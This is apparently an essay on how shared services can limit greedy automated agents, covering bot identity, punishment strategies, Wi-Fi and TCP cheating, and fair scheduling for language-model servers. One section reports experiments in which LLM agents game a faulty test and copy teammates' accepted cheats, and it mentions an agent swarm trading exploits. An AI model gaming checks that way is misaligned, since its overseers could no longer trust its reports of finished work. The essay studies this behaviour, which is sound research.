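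The method identifies only bots whose operators want them recognised. A greedy crawler can leave its requests unsigned and pose as a person using a browser. Wikimedia's staff had to trace the 2026 traffic themselves, so apparently no signature identified its source. An operator can also register 100 domains for perhaps a thousand dollars a year and sign with a different key for each. To give operators a reason to sign, a site could give signed bots a generous allowance and unsigned ones very little, but it would still have to tell unsigned bots from people. It would also have to start new domains on a small allowance, or an operator could get another generous allowance with each new domain.

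That last rule favours companies that sites already know. Tori Noble, writing in Techdirt in June 2026, accused some companies of trying to build their business models into IETF standards. Noble accepts that AI bots can strain sites or take them offline, but points out that journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access. If sites admit only bots from a list of approved operators, whoever keeps the list decides which of these groups get access. Sites could also use the same identities to bill crawlers. *Mining the commons* reports that Wikimedia has already turned to licensing deals with AI companies.

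### Identifiers for agents and the privacy objection

A signature from a large AI company does little to identify which of its millions of users is behind a request. If a site can only limit the whole company, one user's greedy agent uses up the allowance of all the others. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) therefore proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, with information about the instance that others can look up. For sharing capacity, an identifier would need to show which agents belong to the same user. The AI company could give each user a code and promise that all of that user's sub-agents carry it. The site would have to trust the company not to invent users, which makes the company the authority that Douceur thought necessary.

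A fixed code would let websites follow a person from site to site. An agent might look up a disease on one site and apply for a job on another, and the two sites could connect the visits by comparing their logs. The company can reduce this risk by giving each user a different code for every site. Each site can still count a user's requests and remember past behaviour, but two sites cannot match their records without the help of the company, which can still see all of the user's visits.

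Anonymous tokens offer stronger protection. An issuer checks a person once and gives out, say, 100 tokens a day, which it signs without seeing their final form. The person's agent spends one token per request. The site can verify that a token is genuine and unused, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell whose it is. The IETF published standards for such tokens, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. The tokens firmly limit what a person can gain by splitting an agent, since 50 sub-agents would still share the same 100 tokens, although people could sell tokens they don't need.

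Because of this privacy, a site cannot recognise a returning agent. It can't make an agent that came back too early wait longer next time, or collect the dozens of observations that a statistical test needs. Tokens can limit how much each person takes in a day, but any penalty that depends on past behaviour requires a lasting identity.

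## Punishment and the norm of yielding

If others can recognise a greedy agent when it returns, they can punish it later for what it takes now. In the earlier example of a channel shared by two agents, each gets 1/4 per round if both yield, and a lone cheater gets 1/2. If the game is played once, cheating is the better choice. But if the two meet repeatedly and the victim responds to cheating by sending constantly from then on, the cheater gets 1/2 once and 0 in every later round.

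Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. If the only reason to discount the future is a 10% chance each round that the contact ends, δ is 0.9. Yielding forever is worth

1/4 + δ/4 + δ²/4 + … = (1/4)/(1 − δ),

while cheating is worth 1/2. Yielding is at least as good when 1 − δ ≤ 1/2, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because sending constantly costs the victim nothing against an agent that already sends in every slot.

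A round in this model lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating, so slower detection makes rounds longer and δ smaller. An AI agent that makes one call and shuts down has a δ near zero, but its operator's account may last for years, so penalties have to apply to the account.

### The cost of punishing by mistake

Suppose that in each round a false alarm triggers permanent breakdown with probability *f*, even though both agents yielded. The value of yielding, *V*, is then 1/4 now plus δ*V* later if no false alarm occurs:

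*V* = 1/4 + δ(1 − *f*)*V*, so *V* = (1/4)/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)).

Yielding is now at least as good as cheating when δ(1 − *f*) ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9 and a 5% false alarm rate, the left side is 0.855, so agents still have reason to yield. But false alarms reduce the value of yielding by almost a third, from 2.5 to about 1.7, because they trigger punishments when nobody has cheated.

A shorter breakdown avoids most of this loss. The table keeps δ at 0.9 and *f* at 5%, and assumes that the agents go back to yielding afterward.

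| Length of breakdown | Value of yielding | Value of cheating once, then yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.39 | 2.44 |
| 2 rounds | 2.30 | 2.18 |
| Permanent | 1.72 | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is too short to deter cheating, but two are enough. Longer punishments do more harm after a false alarm without changing what a rational agent does.

Penalties can also increase with the number of past violations. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes these graduated sanctions, an idea from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. A small initial penalty acts as a warning, so an agent can correct a mistake before cooperation breaks down. For an API, an account might have to wait only the seconds it skipped after its first early retry, but an hour after its tenth.

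Punishment has to last longer in larger groups. In a design by Phan and colleagues, each node counts its own successful transmissions over a review period. If there are too few, it suspects a cheater and sends constantly for a limited time. When review periods are long and *N* nodes share a channel, the punishment must last about *N* − 1 times as long as the review to deter a node that always sends. This is because the cheater gains *N* − 1 extra shares of the channel in each slot before the punishment and loses only one share in each slot during it. With 20 nodes, the punishment must last about 19 times as long as the review.

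In one design for five nodes, the review lasts 23 slots and any punishment lasts 90. False alarms then reduce the group's throughput by about 12% even if nobody cheats. Longer reviews reduce this loss but give a cheater more time before anyone responds.

### Cheaters that police one another

Čagalj and colleagues designed penalties for Wi-Fi stations that already cheat and want to avoid the collapse that unrestrained cheating causes. Each cheater measures every station's throughput over an observation period of length *T*. If station *j* gets more than station *i* by over a set tolerance, *i* jams *j*'s frames for

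(*rⱼ*/*rᵢ* − 1) × *T*,

where *r* is throughput. With a 20-second period, a station that got twice as much as *i* is jammed for 20 seconds, and one that got 10% more for 2 seconds. Over the observation and the jamming together, both stations end up with the same amount of data, so *j* keeps no advantage. The jamming garbles only the body of each frame. Other stations can still read the header and don't wait longer than they need to.

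A jammed station can respond by widening its contention window. In simulations with 20 stations, ten of them cheaters, most of the cheaters used a window of 30, the best common choice for them. The others began with smaller windows. These are the average throughputs in bytes per second:

| | One at window 10, stays there | One at window 10, adapts | Three at 5, 10 and 15, stay there | Three at 5, 10 and 15, adapt |
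|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviating cheaters | 7,650 | 11,577 | 2,565–2,843 | 10,185–10,356 |
| Other cheaters | 7,826 | 11,448 | 2,544 | 10,172 |
| Rule-following stations | 1,286 | 2,318 | 270 | 1,981 |

The penalties worked as intended in that no deviating cheater gained much over the other cheaters. But when three of them refused to adapt, every station lost most of its throughput, and the rule-following stations lost 86%. Such a penalty deters a rational cheater with little harm to the other stations because the cheater soon gives way. The harm continues if the cheater is a faulty station that cannot respond.

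The cheaters also need to find the best window without knowing how many stations there are. In the procedure Čagalj and colleagues propose, the cheaters all start with a small window, and one of them widens its own slightly after a random delay. It then gets less throughput than the others, so it jams them until they match its window. They repeat the process until throughput stops rising. In a network of 20 stations, seven cheaters moved from a window of 5 to one of 20, the best for them.

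This restores order only among the cheaters. Even in the best cases in the table, stations that followed the Wi-Fi standard got about a fifth as much as each cheater.

### Honest stations that push back

Jamming requires changes to the hardware of a wireless card. Banchs, Ortin and colleagues (2013), in *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs*, instead had honest stations respond to a cheater by shrinking their own windows, which ordinary cards allow. About ten times a second, each station *i* changes its sending probability by

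γ × [(the sum of *rⱼ* − *rᵢ* over all other stations *j*) − *F*].

When other stations get more than station *i*, the sum is positive, so station *i* sends more often. The term *F* pulls its sending probability back towards the value that is best for everyone. *F* depends on *D*, the total throughput the channel loses compared with its best setting. For a station above the best probability, *F* = *D*/*n*, where *n* is the number of stations.

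Suppose ten stations could each get 1 megabit per second, and a cheater's aggression and the others' response reduce the total from 10 to 8. Then *D* is 2. Once the honest stations stop adjusting, the bracket is zero, so the cheater gets *D*/*n* = 0.2 more than each of them. The honest stations get 0.78 each and the cheater gets 0.98, slightly less than the 1 megabit per second it would have got by following the rule. Banchs and colleagues proved that a single selfish station can never get more in the long run than it would if every station followed the rule, however it varies its settings.

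The factor γ determines how strongly stations react. If it is too large, they punish one another's punishments and throughput collapses. The system is sure to return to the best setting from any starting point if

γ < *S*/[*nl*(1 − *p*/2)ⁿ⁻²],

where *p* is the best common sending probability, *S* the average slot duration at that probability and *l* the frame length. Banchs and colleagues recommend half this limit. In a simulation with ten stations, a cheater that cut its window to 2 then lost its advantage within tens of seconds. A γ ten times larger made the windows swing wildly. With one ten times smaller, the cheater was still gaining about 1 megabit per second after five minutes.

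A comparison of the method of Banchs and colleagues with an earlier scheme, CRISP, shows how a false alarm can set off lasting retaliation. Fifteen honest stations shared a channel, and one of them had a burst of transmission errors for one second. Under both schemes, the others' higher throughput led that station to classify them as cheaters. With the method of Banchs and colleagues, it briefly sent more aggressively, and then all stations returned to normal. With CRISP, the others retaliated against its punishment, and total throughput stayed close to zero for the rest of the 300-second run.

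The method also worked on three ordinary laptops, two of which sent data to the third. When both senders used the method, each got 14.9 megabits per second. If one sender used it, the other did best by using it too.

The main objection to this kind of penalty is that it harms bystanders. In the ten-station example, the cheater ends up 2% worse off and each honest station 22% worse off. Jamming at least targets one station's frames, while a more aggressive window takes capacity from everyone. The guarantee also covers only one selfish station at a time.

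An API provider does not need such collective punishment because it can delay a single account. Agents that call an API could not use it properly either, because they cannot see how much service the others receive. An agent that treated each refusal as a sign of cheating and retried faster would punish every other user and help cause a retry storm.

### Why most internet senders yield without a threat

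TCP senders have mostly slowed down in response to congestion since the late 1980s, although hardly anything punishes those that don't. One reason is that people use the congestion control that comes with their operating system, usually without knowing it exists, so a few groups of developers choose it for billions of machines. A vendor whose software runs on most of the computers sharing a link would also gain little by making it greedier, because its own users would crowd one another out.

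Most individuals would also gain little from rewriting TCP, because many transfers are too short for congestion control to matter much. Few of those who would gain have the skill to do it.

A norm that rests on defaults, small gains and lack of skill should be weakest with a sender that controls its own servers, employs experts and profits from speed. Google was such a sender when it introduced a new congestion control algorithm, BBR, in 2016. Van Jacobson, who had designed TCP's response to congestion in the 1980s, helped design it. BBR sets its sending rate using estimates of a path's maximum delivery rate and minimum round-trip time. The first version largely ignored packet loss because loss often signals congestion too late on links with large queues and can occur without congestion on others.

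A sender that ignores packet losses can also crowd out senders that slow down in response to them. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) examined why a single BBR flow could take about 40% of a link shared with as many as 16 ordinary flows, when an equal share would have been 6%. If the sharing rule is to be TCP-friendly, BBR was greedy in that situation, whatever its designers intended.

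BBR nevertheless spread quickly. *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra et al., 2019) estimated that 22% of the 20,000 most popular websites used it and that it carried more than 40% of internet traffic. No collapse followed. BBR still limits how much data it has in transit, and Google revised later versions to respond to losses after researchers criticised the first one. *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?* (Mishra et al., 2022) calculated that BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it, so the internet may settle into a mixture of BBR and older algorithms.

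The rule of halving the window after a loss therefore broke down within a few years, once a large sender had reason to abandon it. The broader norm against overloading the network held up better. Unlike an anonymous sender, Google had reasons to respond to complaints, because it had published its algorithm and had its own users on both sides of many congested links.

AI agents have some of the same protection, because common software development kits back off by default. But an agent can gain a lot by retrying early on a busy service. Skill is also no longer much of a barrier, since agents can write their own polling programs, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

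### Penalties for agents that learn

In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), Alqithami (2025) tested an automatic enforcement system on simulated agents that compete for a shared resource. The agents were small programs trained by trial and error, not language models. At each step, every agent requested an amount of the resource, and a scheduler kept the total within capacity. Any allocation above a threshold counted as greedy.

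The Adaptive Accountability Framework logs what agents do and monitors for lasting changes in behaviour. When it detects one, it estimates which agents are responsible. It then lowers their rewards as a penalty and "patches" their policies by changing their decision rules directly.

Across 324 combinations of settings in two games, the framework reduced violations in 96% of cases compared with ordinary learning. The median reduction was only 11.9%. The results for the resource game without any saboteurs show which parts mattered:

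| Violation rate | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Penalties only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Policy patches only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Full framework | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Hard limit on allocations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalties had no visible effect. This appears to conflict with the paper's proof that violations stay below a ceiling if the total penalty exceeds the most a cheater can gain. The penalties in the test may have been too small to meet that condition, or the agents may have learned too slowly to respond. Patching did reduce greed, but an API provider cannot rewrite its customers' agents. It can, however, impose a hard limit, which eliminated violations and gave the agents the highest total reward.

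The framework also had no effect when Alqithami removed the part that identifies the responsible agents. Without that part, an enforcement system can detect a problem but can't determine which agents to patch.

### Whether language models punish one another

Punishment by peers poses a second dilemma, since the punisher gives something up to punish and everyone else shares the benefit. People often punish anyway. To see whether language models do, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. Agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each agent got 20 more tokens, which it could keep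 or spend. It could use one token to give another agent one token as a reward, or to punish another agent by taking away three of its tokens.

This experiment was based on one with people, who punished 1.66 times for every reward. None of the models punished more often than it rewarded. GPT-4o never punished, and Llama 3.3 punished once for about every 17 rewards. Yet Llama's agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the people's 18.3, so their cooperation can't have depended much on punishment. Several models trained to reason at length contributed much less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions.

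These models are now old. A reward only moved tokens from one agent to another, but a punishment destroyed four tokens in total, so an agent that cared about the group's wealth had a reason to avoid punishing.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that agents wrote themselves with rules that an automated search had found in advance. Six agents built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, could propose rules every ten turns and vote on them. In the public goods game, the search produced two rules, which told agents to contribute everything and to pay a token to punish anyone who didn't. Groups scored 0.47 on a measure of their success under these rules, 0.38 under the rules that agents wrote and 0.33 without rules.

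Niranjani and colleagues report that the agents never proposed punishment in 30 runs. This must mean that the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another, because the paper's list of examples includes a "5% penalty for contributions below threshold". Only ten of the 30 runs were of the public goods game, where such punishment was an available move.

The imposed rules failed when the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value. Agents under these rules kept contributing and punishing, and scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for agents that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for agents without rules. A rule that punishes agents for not waiting could do similar harm if it stayed in force when a server had spare capacity.

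The threat of future punishment also works only if agents look ahead, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested small and medium-sized Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round game. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory predicts. But they kept cooperating in the last round, when defection could no longer be punished. Teo also describes a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models did defect in the last round. Models like these would respond to deterrence, but they would also notice when their job was about to end and the threat no longer applied.

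### Cheating that spreads after rejection

Agents that can see one another's work may learn from it that a rule doesn't matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid also showed some agents a record of their teammates' code, and could edit that record. The figures below come from separate experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

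| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The note about the audit comes closest here to deterrence by example. It reduced copying, but two-thirds of agents still copied a method after just reading that a teammate had been penalised for it. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway.

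Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too. Only the permission effect is likely to carry over to rate limits, since an agent doesn't need an example to retry early. But if early retries sometimes succeed, a shared log of those successes would mark them as accepted. A provider can avoid this by refusing every early retry, even when a place is free.

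Warnings from peers required almost no resources and often worked better than rejection. When a record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which a swarm of agents picked up exploits from one another through a message board. There was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop this. The agents that found the board had probably already started looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much the board changed their behaviour.

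### Training, prompts and sanctions compared

A norm of yielding could come from a model's training, from the default prompt that tells it how to behave, or from sanctions. Training had the strongest effect in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats as the other models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result covers only one model on one kind of task, and another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Opus model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

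Prompts did less to prevent cheating, although every agent in those experiments had an instruction not to cheat. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforcement in a simulated market where pairs of AI firms could collude by dividing up products. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Adding a ban to the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When a separate program monitored the market and applied penalties announced in advance, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Collusion differs from greed for capacity, but in both cases an agent profits from breaking a rule in its prompt.

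Unlike Alqithami's learners, these agents could read the penalties before they acted, which may be why the penalties worked. A provider that wants to deter greedy language-model agents should therefore state the consequence in the refusal, for example that a retry before 12:00:30 will add a minute to the wait. The message helps only if the software running the agent passes it to the model.

Peer sanctions look least suited to shared services, because the models tested seldom punish and callers of an API can't see who is cheating. The gatekeeper can see more and can penalise one account without hurting the rest, but its penalties can't deter an agent that will never return. Only training or a default can make such an agent wait. A company that trains a widely used model is in much the same position as the operating-system vendors were, since it sets the behaviour of millions of agents, many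 of which compete with one another. It also sells speed to its customers, as Google did when it replaced TCP's rule with its own.

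## Schedulers that limit what greed can take

A scheduler is the part of a server or router that decides whose request comes next. If it serves requests in an order that makes extra requests useless, the gatekeeper has less need to deter greedy agents. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests a minute and three agents ask for 2, 4 and 100. If the scheduler divides the capacity in proportion to the requests, the agents get 0.19, 0.38 and 9.43 respectively. An overloaded first-come, first-served queue has much the same effect.

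Max-min fairness gives the three agents 2, 4 and 4. An equal split would give each agent 3.33, but the first needs only 2, which leaves 8 for the other two, or 4 each. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) define max-min fairness by three conditions in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*. No user gets more than it asked for, no other allocation that meets the first condition gives more to the user with the least, and the same holds for the remaining users once that user and its share are removed.

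The table shows what happens if an agent inflates its request.

| Requests | Proportional division | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 100 | 0.19, 0.38, 9.43 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 2, 4, 1,000 | 0.02, 0.04, 9.94 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 2, 40, 100 | 0.14, 2.82, 7.04 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 100, 4, 100 | 4.90, 0.20, 4.90 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |

Under proportional division, an agent always gets more by requesting more. Under max-min fairness, the second and third agents get 4 no matter how much they exaggerate. In the last row, the first agent gets 1.33 more than it can use, so its lie takes resources from the others without benefiting itself. Max-min fairness is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting its needs, although a careless or malicious agent can still do some harm.

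The same rule would have removed the incentive to overload the server in Huang and colleagues' simulation, because each of the five agents would have got 4 units for any request of 4 or more.

Demers and colleagues point out that the definition assumes all users have an equal right to the resource. A scheduler can give users different weights, but then somebody has to decide who deserves more, which they call a "truly vexing problem" of politics.

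### Fair queueing

Packets reach a router one at a time, so it cannot collect everyone's requests and then divide up the link. Nagle proposed a separate queue for each source, with the router taking one packet from each queue in turn and skipping the empty ones. A host that floods the router only lengthens its own queue. A host's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting, because it then never misses a turn and its packets get through as fast as possible. If it floods the router badly enough, all its packets expire in the queue.

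Nagle's version ignores the size of packets. If one source sends 1,000-byte packets and another sends 40-byte packets, the first gets 25 times as much of the link from the same number of turns. Demers and colleagues corrected this by imagining a router that sends one bit from each queue in turn, and working out when each packet would finish:

1. Let *R*(*t*) be the number of rounds that the imaginary router has completed by time *t*.
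2. A packet that arrives at time *t* starts in round *S* = max(*F*ₚ, *R*(*t*)), where *F*ₚ is the round in which the same source's previous packet finishes.
3. A packet of *P* bits finishes in round *F* = *S* + *P*.
4. Whenever the link is free, the real router sends the waiting packet with the smallest *F*.

Suppose sources A and B have long queues, A's of 3-bit packets and B's of 1-bit packets. One of A's packets finishes in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and one of B's finishes in every round. The router therefore sends three of B's packets for each of A's, and both sources get the same number of bits. A source cannot save up turns by staying silent, because *S* is never earlier than the current round. The total sent for each source always stays within one maximum-size packet of what the imaginary router would have sent.

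In one simulation, a source sent packets at twice the speed of the outgoing link and never slowed down. With a first-come, first-served queue, it almost completely shut out a file transfer and an interactive session. Fair queueing gave both of these their fair share, but the flooding source got much less than its own because the router counted even dropped packets toward that source's usage.

Fair queueing also helps light users. Suppose three file transfers keep 15 packets in a router, and a light user occasionally sends one packet. If the router serves packets in order of arrival, the formulas of Demers and colleagues give that packet a wait of about 14.5 times as long as it takes to send one packet. With fair queueing, the wait falls to about 1.5 times as long. An AI agent that makes a few calls a day would benefit similarly when it shares a server with agents that make thousands.

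### What selfish users do under Fair Share

Users may change their behaviour once they know how a scheduler works. *Making Greed Work in Networks* (Shenker, 1995) examines the outcome when each user acts only in its own interest. In its model, *N* users share one switch that can serve an average of one packet per unit of time. User *i* chooses a sending rate *rᵢ* and ends up with an average of *cᵢ* packets in the queue. Each user wants a high rate and a short queue, but users may weigh the two differently.

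If the rates add up to *x*, the queue as a whole holds

*g*(*x*) = *x*/(1 − *x*)

packets on average, whatever the order of service. The scheduler can only decide whose packets do the waiting. In a first-come, first-served queue, each user's share of the waiting packets equals its share of the traffic. Shenker's Fair Share rule uses priorities instead. With three users at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it works as follows:

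- The top class contains traffic at a rate of 0.1 from each user, which is all of the lightest user's traffic.
- The second class contains a further 0.1 from each of the other two.
- The lowest class contains the remaining 0.3 from the heaviest user.

Packets in a higher class always go first. The table gives the average number of packets each user has in the queue, before and after the heaviest user raises its rate from 0.5 to 0.6.

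| | User at 0.1 | User at 0.2 | Heaviest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, heaviest at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| First come, first served, heaviest at 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Fair Share, heaviest at 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.43 |
| Fair Share, heaviest at 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 8.43 |

In a first-come, first-served queue, the heaviest user doubles the others' queues by sending more. Under Fair Share, only its own queue grows, so it has to consider the full effect of its extra traffic when deciding how much to send.

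Shenker proved several guarantees for Fair Share:

- There is always exactly one Nash equilibrium, and users reach it by any reasonable method of trial and error.
- A user that adjusts its rate to suit itself never prefers another user's combination of rate and queue to its own, whatever the others do.
- A user cannot gain by studying how the others react and exploiting it.
- A user's queue is never longer than it would be if all *N* users sent at that user's rate. For the user at 0.1, this limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.3) = 0.14, as in the table.
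- If users reported their preferences to the switch and it computed the equilibrium for them, honesty would be their best policy.

Fair Share is the only rule with these properties among those that meet a technical condition and under which a user that sends more lengthens its own queue and never shortens anyone else's. But no rule of this kind can guarantee an efficient outcome, in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Fair Share reaches an efficient equilibrium if all users have the same preferences, while a first-come, first-served queue never reaches one.

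The proofs assume a single switch, and Shenker left networks of several switches as an open problem. They also assume that users' packets arrive at random times at a steady average rate. Agents that start a job, send a burst of calls and disappear don't fit this description well, and they don't last long enough for trial and error. The guarantees apply to Fair Share and support fair queueing only by analogy, because Shenker says the two follow from the same intuition but claims no mathematical link.

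### Dividing processors and memory together

Jobs on a shared cluster need both processors and memory, and users need them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and the rule equalises those fractions across users.

Their example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of agent 2's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. One task of agent 1 takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. For agent 2, the fractions are 1/3 and 1/18, so its dominant resource is processors. If agent 1 runs *y* tasks and agent 2 runs *z*, the scheduler makes both as large as possible subject to

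- *y* + 3*z* ≤ 9 (processors),
- 4*y* + *z* ≤ 18 (memory),
- 2*y*/9 = *z*/3 (equal dominant shares).

The solution is *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. Agent 1 gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and agent 2 gets 6 processors and 2 GB. Each has two-thirds of its dominant resource, and 4 GB stay free because all the processors are allocated.

Agent 2 cannot get a third task by lying. To run three tasks, it would need more than 6 processors, so its dominant share would exceed two-thirds. The rule would then have to raise agent 1's dominant share above two-thirds as well, giving agent 1 more than 12 GB and therefore more than 3 processors. Together, the agents would need more than the 9 processors available. Some lies would even leave agent 2 worse off. If it claims to need 6 processors per task, it gets 6 processors but only 1 GB, which is enough for one real task.

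Other plausible rules fail this test. Under one, which imitates a market, users start with equal shares of every resource and trade. The presentation by Ghodsi and colleagues shows that agent 2 could raise its share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming that each task needs 2 GB. Users can also easily exploit a scheduler designed to keep the whole cluster busy, because it favours those who claim to need more of whatever is idle.

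Users of real clusters have gamed their schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a cloud provider that set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of data-processing jobs. Some users found that the map quota was low and ran their map work in slots meant for reduce work. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, for instance 80% of the time, so users ran loops that did nothing to raise their utilization. These users were people with a deadline and some knowledge of the system, and AI agents that write their own programs could do the same.

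With *m* resources, dominant resource fairness can achieve as little as about 1/*m* of the greatest possible total benefit, as *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) showed. The paper also proved that this loss is unavoidable for any rule that is strategy-proof, and for any rule that leaves no user envious or worse off than under an equal split.

The proof that agents can't gain by lying assumes that they benefit from a fraction of a task. Parkes and colleagues also showed that if only whole tasks have value, no rule can be efficient and strategy-proof while giving every agent at least what it would get from an equal split. They designed a rule for this case that keeps the other two properties but lets agents gain by lying. A scheduler can avoid part of the problem by measuring what each user consumes instead of asking, but users can also deceive measurements,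 as those who ran idle loops did.

### Counting tokens on a language-model server

Agents that share a language model compete for time and memory on the graphics processors that run it. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2024) explains why fair queueing does not work for model servers without changes. A router can read a packet's size before sending it, but a model server cannot measure an answer's length until the model has finished it. Output tokens also take more work than input tokens, because the server can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time. Counting requests would be unfair, since a client whose requests have 2,000 tokens would get ten times as many tokens as a client who sends the same number of 200-token requests.

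Their Virtual Token Counter charges clients as it serves them:

1. Each client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the server has room for another request, it takes the oldest one from the waiting client with the lowest counter. It adds the number of input tokens to that counter.
3. Each time the model generates an output token for a client, the server adds 2 to the client's counter.
4. If a client with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the server lifts its counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients now waiting.

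The lift in step 4 stops clients from saving up credit. Suppose client A has been busy and its counter stands at 50,000, while client B has been idle and its counter is still at 2,000. Without the lift, the server would choose B's requests over A's until B had used 48,000 units. Sheng and colleagues tested a version without the lift, and it gave a client far too much service after a quiet period.

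Sadok, Campista and Costa take the opposite view, that schedulers for clusters should consider past use. They argue that dominant resource fairness is unfair in the long run when users' needs change because it ignores past use, and they propose a version that records it. Credit for past restraint would give an agent a reason to yield now. It would also let an agent that has been idle for a week crowd out everyone else for a while, so a provider would have to cap the credit.

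Sheng and colleagues proved that the counter limits how much more service one waiting client can get than another. Let *M* be the number of tokens that fit in the server's working memory at once, *L* the longest permitted prompt, and *w*ₚ and *w*_q the charges for input and output tokens. At any moment, the counters of two waiting clients differ by at most *U* = max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*). A waiting client's counter rises by the service it gets, so the service two clients get over a period differs by at most 2*U*, which is *U* for the gap between their counters at the start plus *U* for the gap at the end. This limit stays the same however long they wait and however many requests either of them sends. Sheng and colleagues also proved that a scheduler that never interrupts a request and never leaves usable memory idle cannot guarantee a limit below *w*_q*M*, about half as much.

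In the main tests, *M* was 10,000 and *w*_q was 2, so the limit was 40,000 units. A request with 256 input and 256 output tokens counts as 768 units, so one client could be about 52 such requests ahead of another. This gap hardly matters to agents that run all day, but an agent whose whole job takes 20 calls could in principle have to wait on every call while the scheduler serves another client, without violating the guarantee.

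In one test, two clients sent 90 and 180 requests a minute to a server that could not keep up with either, and both got the same service. In another, one client sent a steady 30 requests a minute while the other kept increasing its rate, and the first client's response time barely changed. Sheng and colleagues then replayed ten minutes of traffic based on records from a public chatbot site, with 27 clients of very different sizes. The table compares the counter with a first-come, first-served queue and with fixed limits on requests per minute. The gap measures the inequality in service that the clients' different needs don't explain.

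| Scheduler | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 | 309 | 694 | 747 |

The counter reduced inequality without reducing the server's output. A limit of 5 requests a minute was fairer by this measure, leaving much smaller gaps, but it wasted more than half of the server's capacity. A fixed limit refuses requests even when the server is idle, while the counter lets a heavy user take whatever capacity the others leave.

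This approach also avoids false alarms, because the server does not need to decide whether a client is greedy, ignorant or merely busy. A client that floods the server gets as much as any other client with work waiting, so it neither gains nor is penalized. Adding the method to an existing server takes only about 100 lines of code, but many servers lack it. *Justitia* (2025), which presents a scheduler for agents that make several model calls in parallel, reports that the widely used server programs vLLM and SGLang commonly serve requests in order of arrival.

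### Scheduling whole jobs

An agent may need dozens of model calls to finish a job, and its user cares about when the last call finishes. *Justitia* argues that existing schedulers do badly by this standard. Those built for speed may starve agents with large jobs, and those built for fairness, including the Virtual Token Counter, finish jobs later than necessary.

A small example shows how much time equal sharing can waste. Three agents have jobs that would take 2, 4 and 12 minutes on an otherwise idle server. In the first row of the table, all unfinished jobs share the server equally. In the second, the server runs one job at a time, in the order they would finish under equal sharing.

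| | 2-minute job | 4-minute job | 12-minute job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
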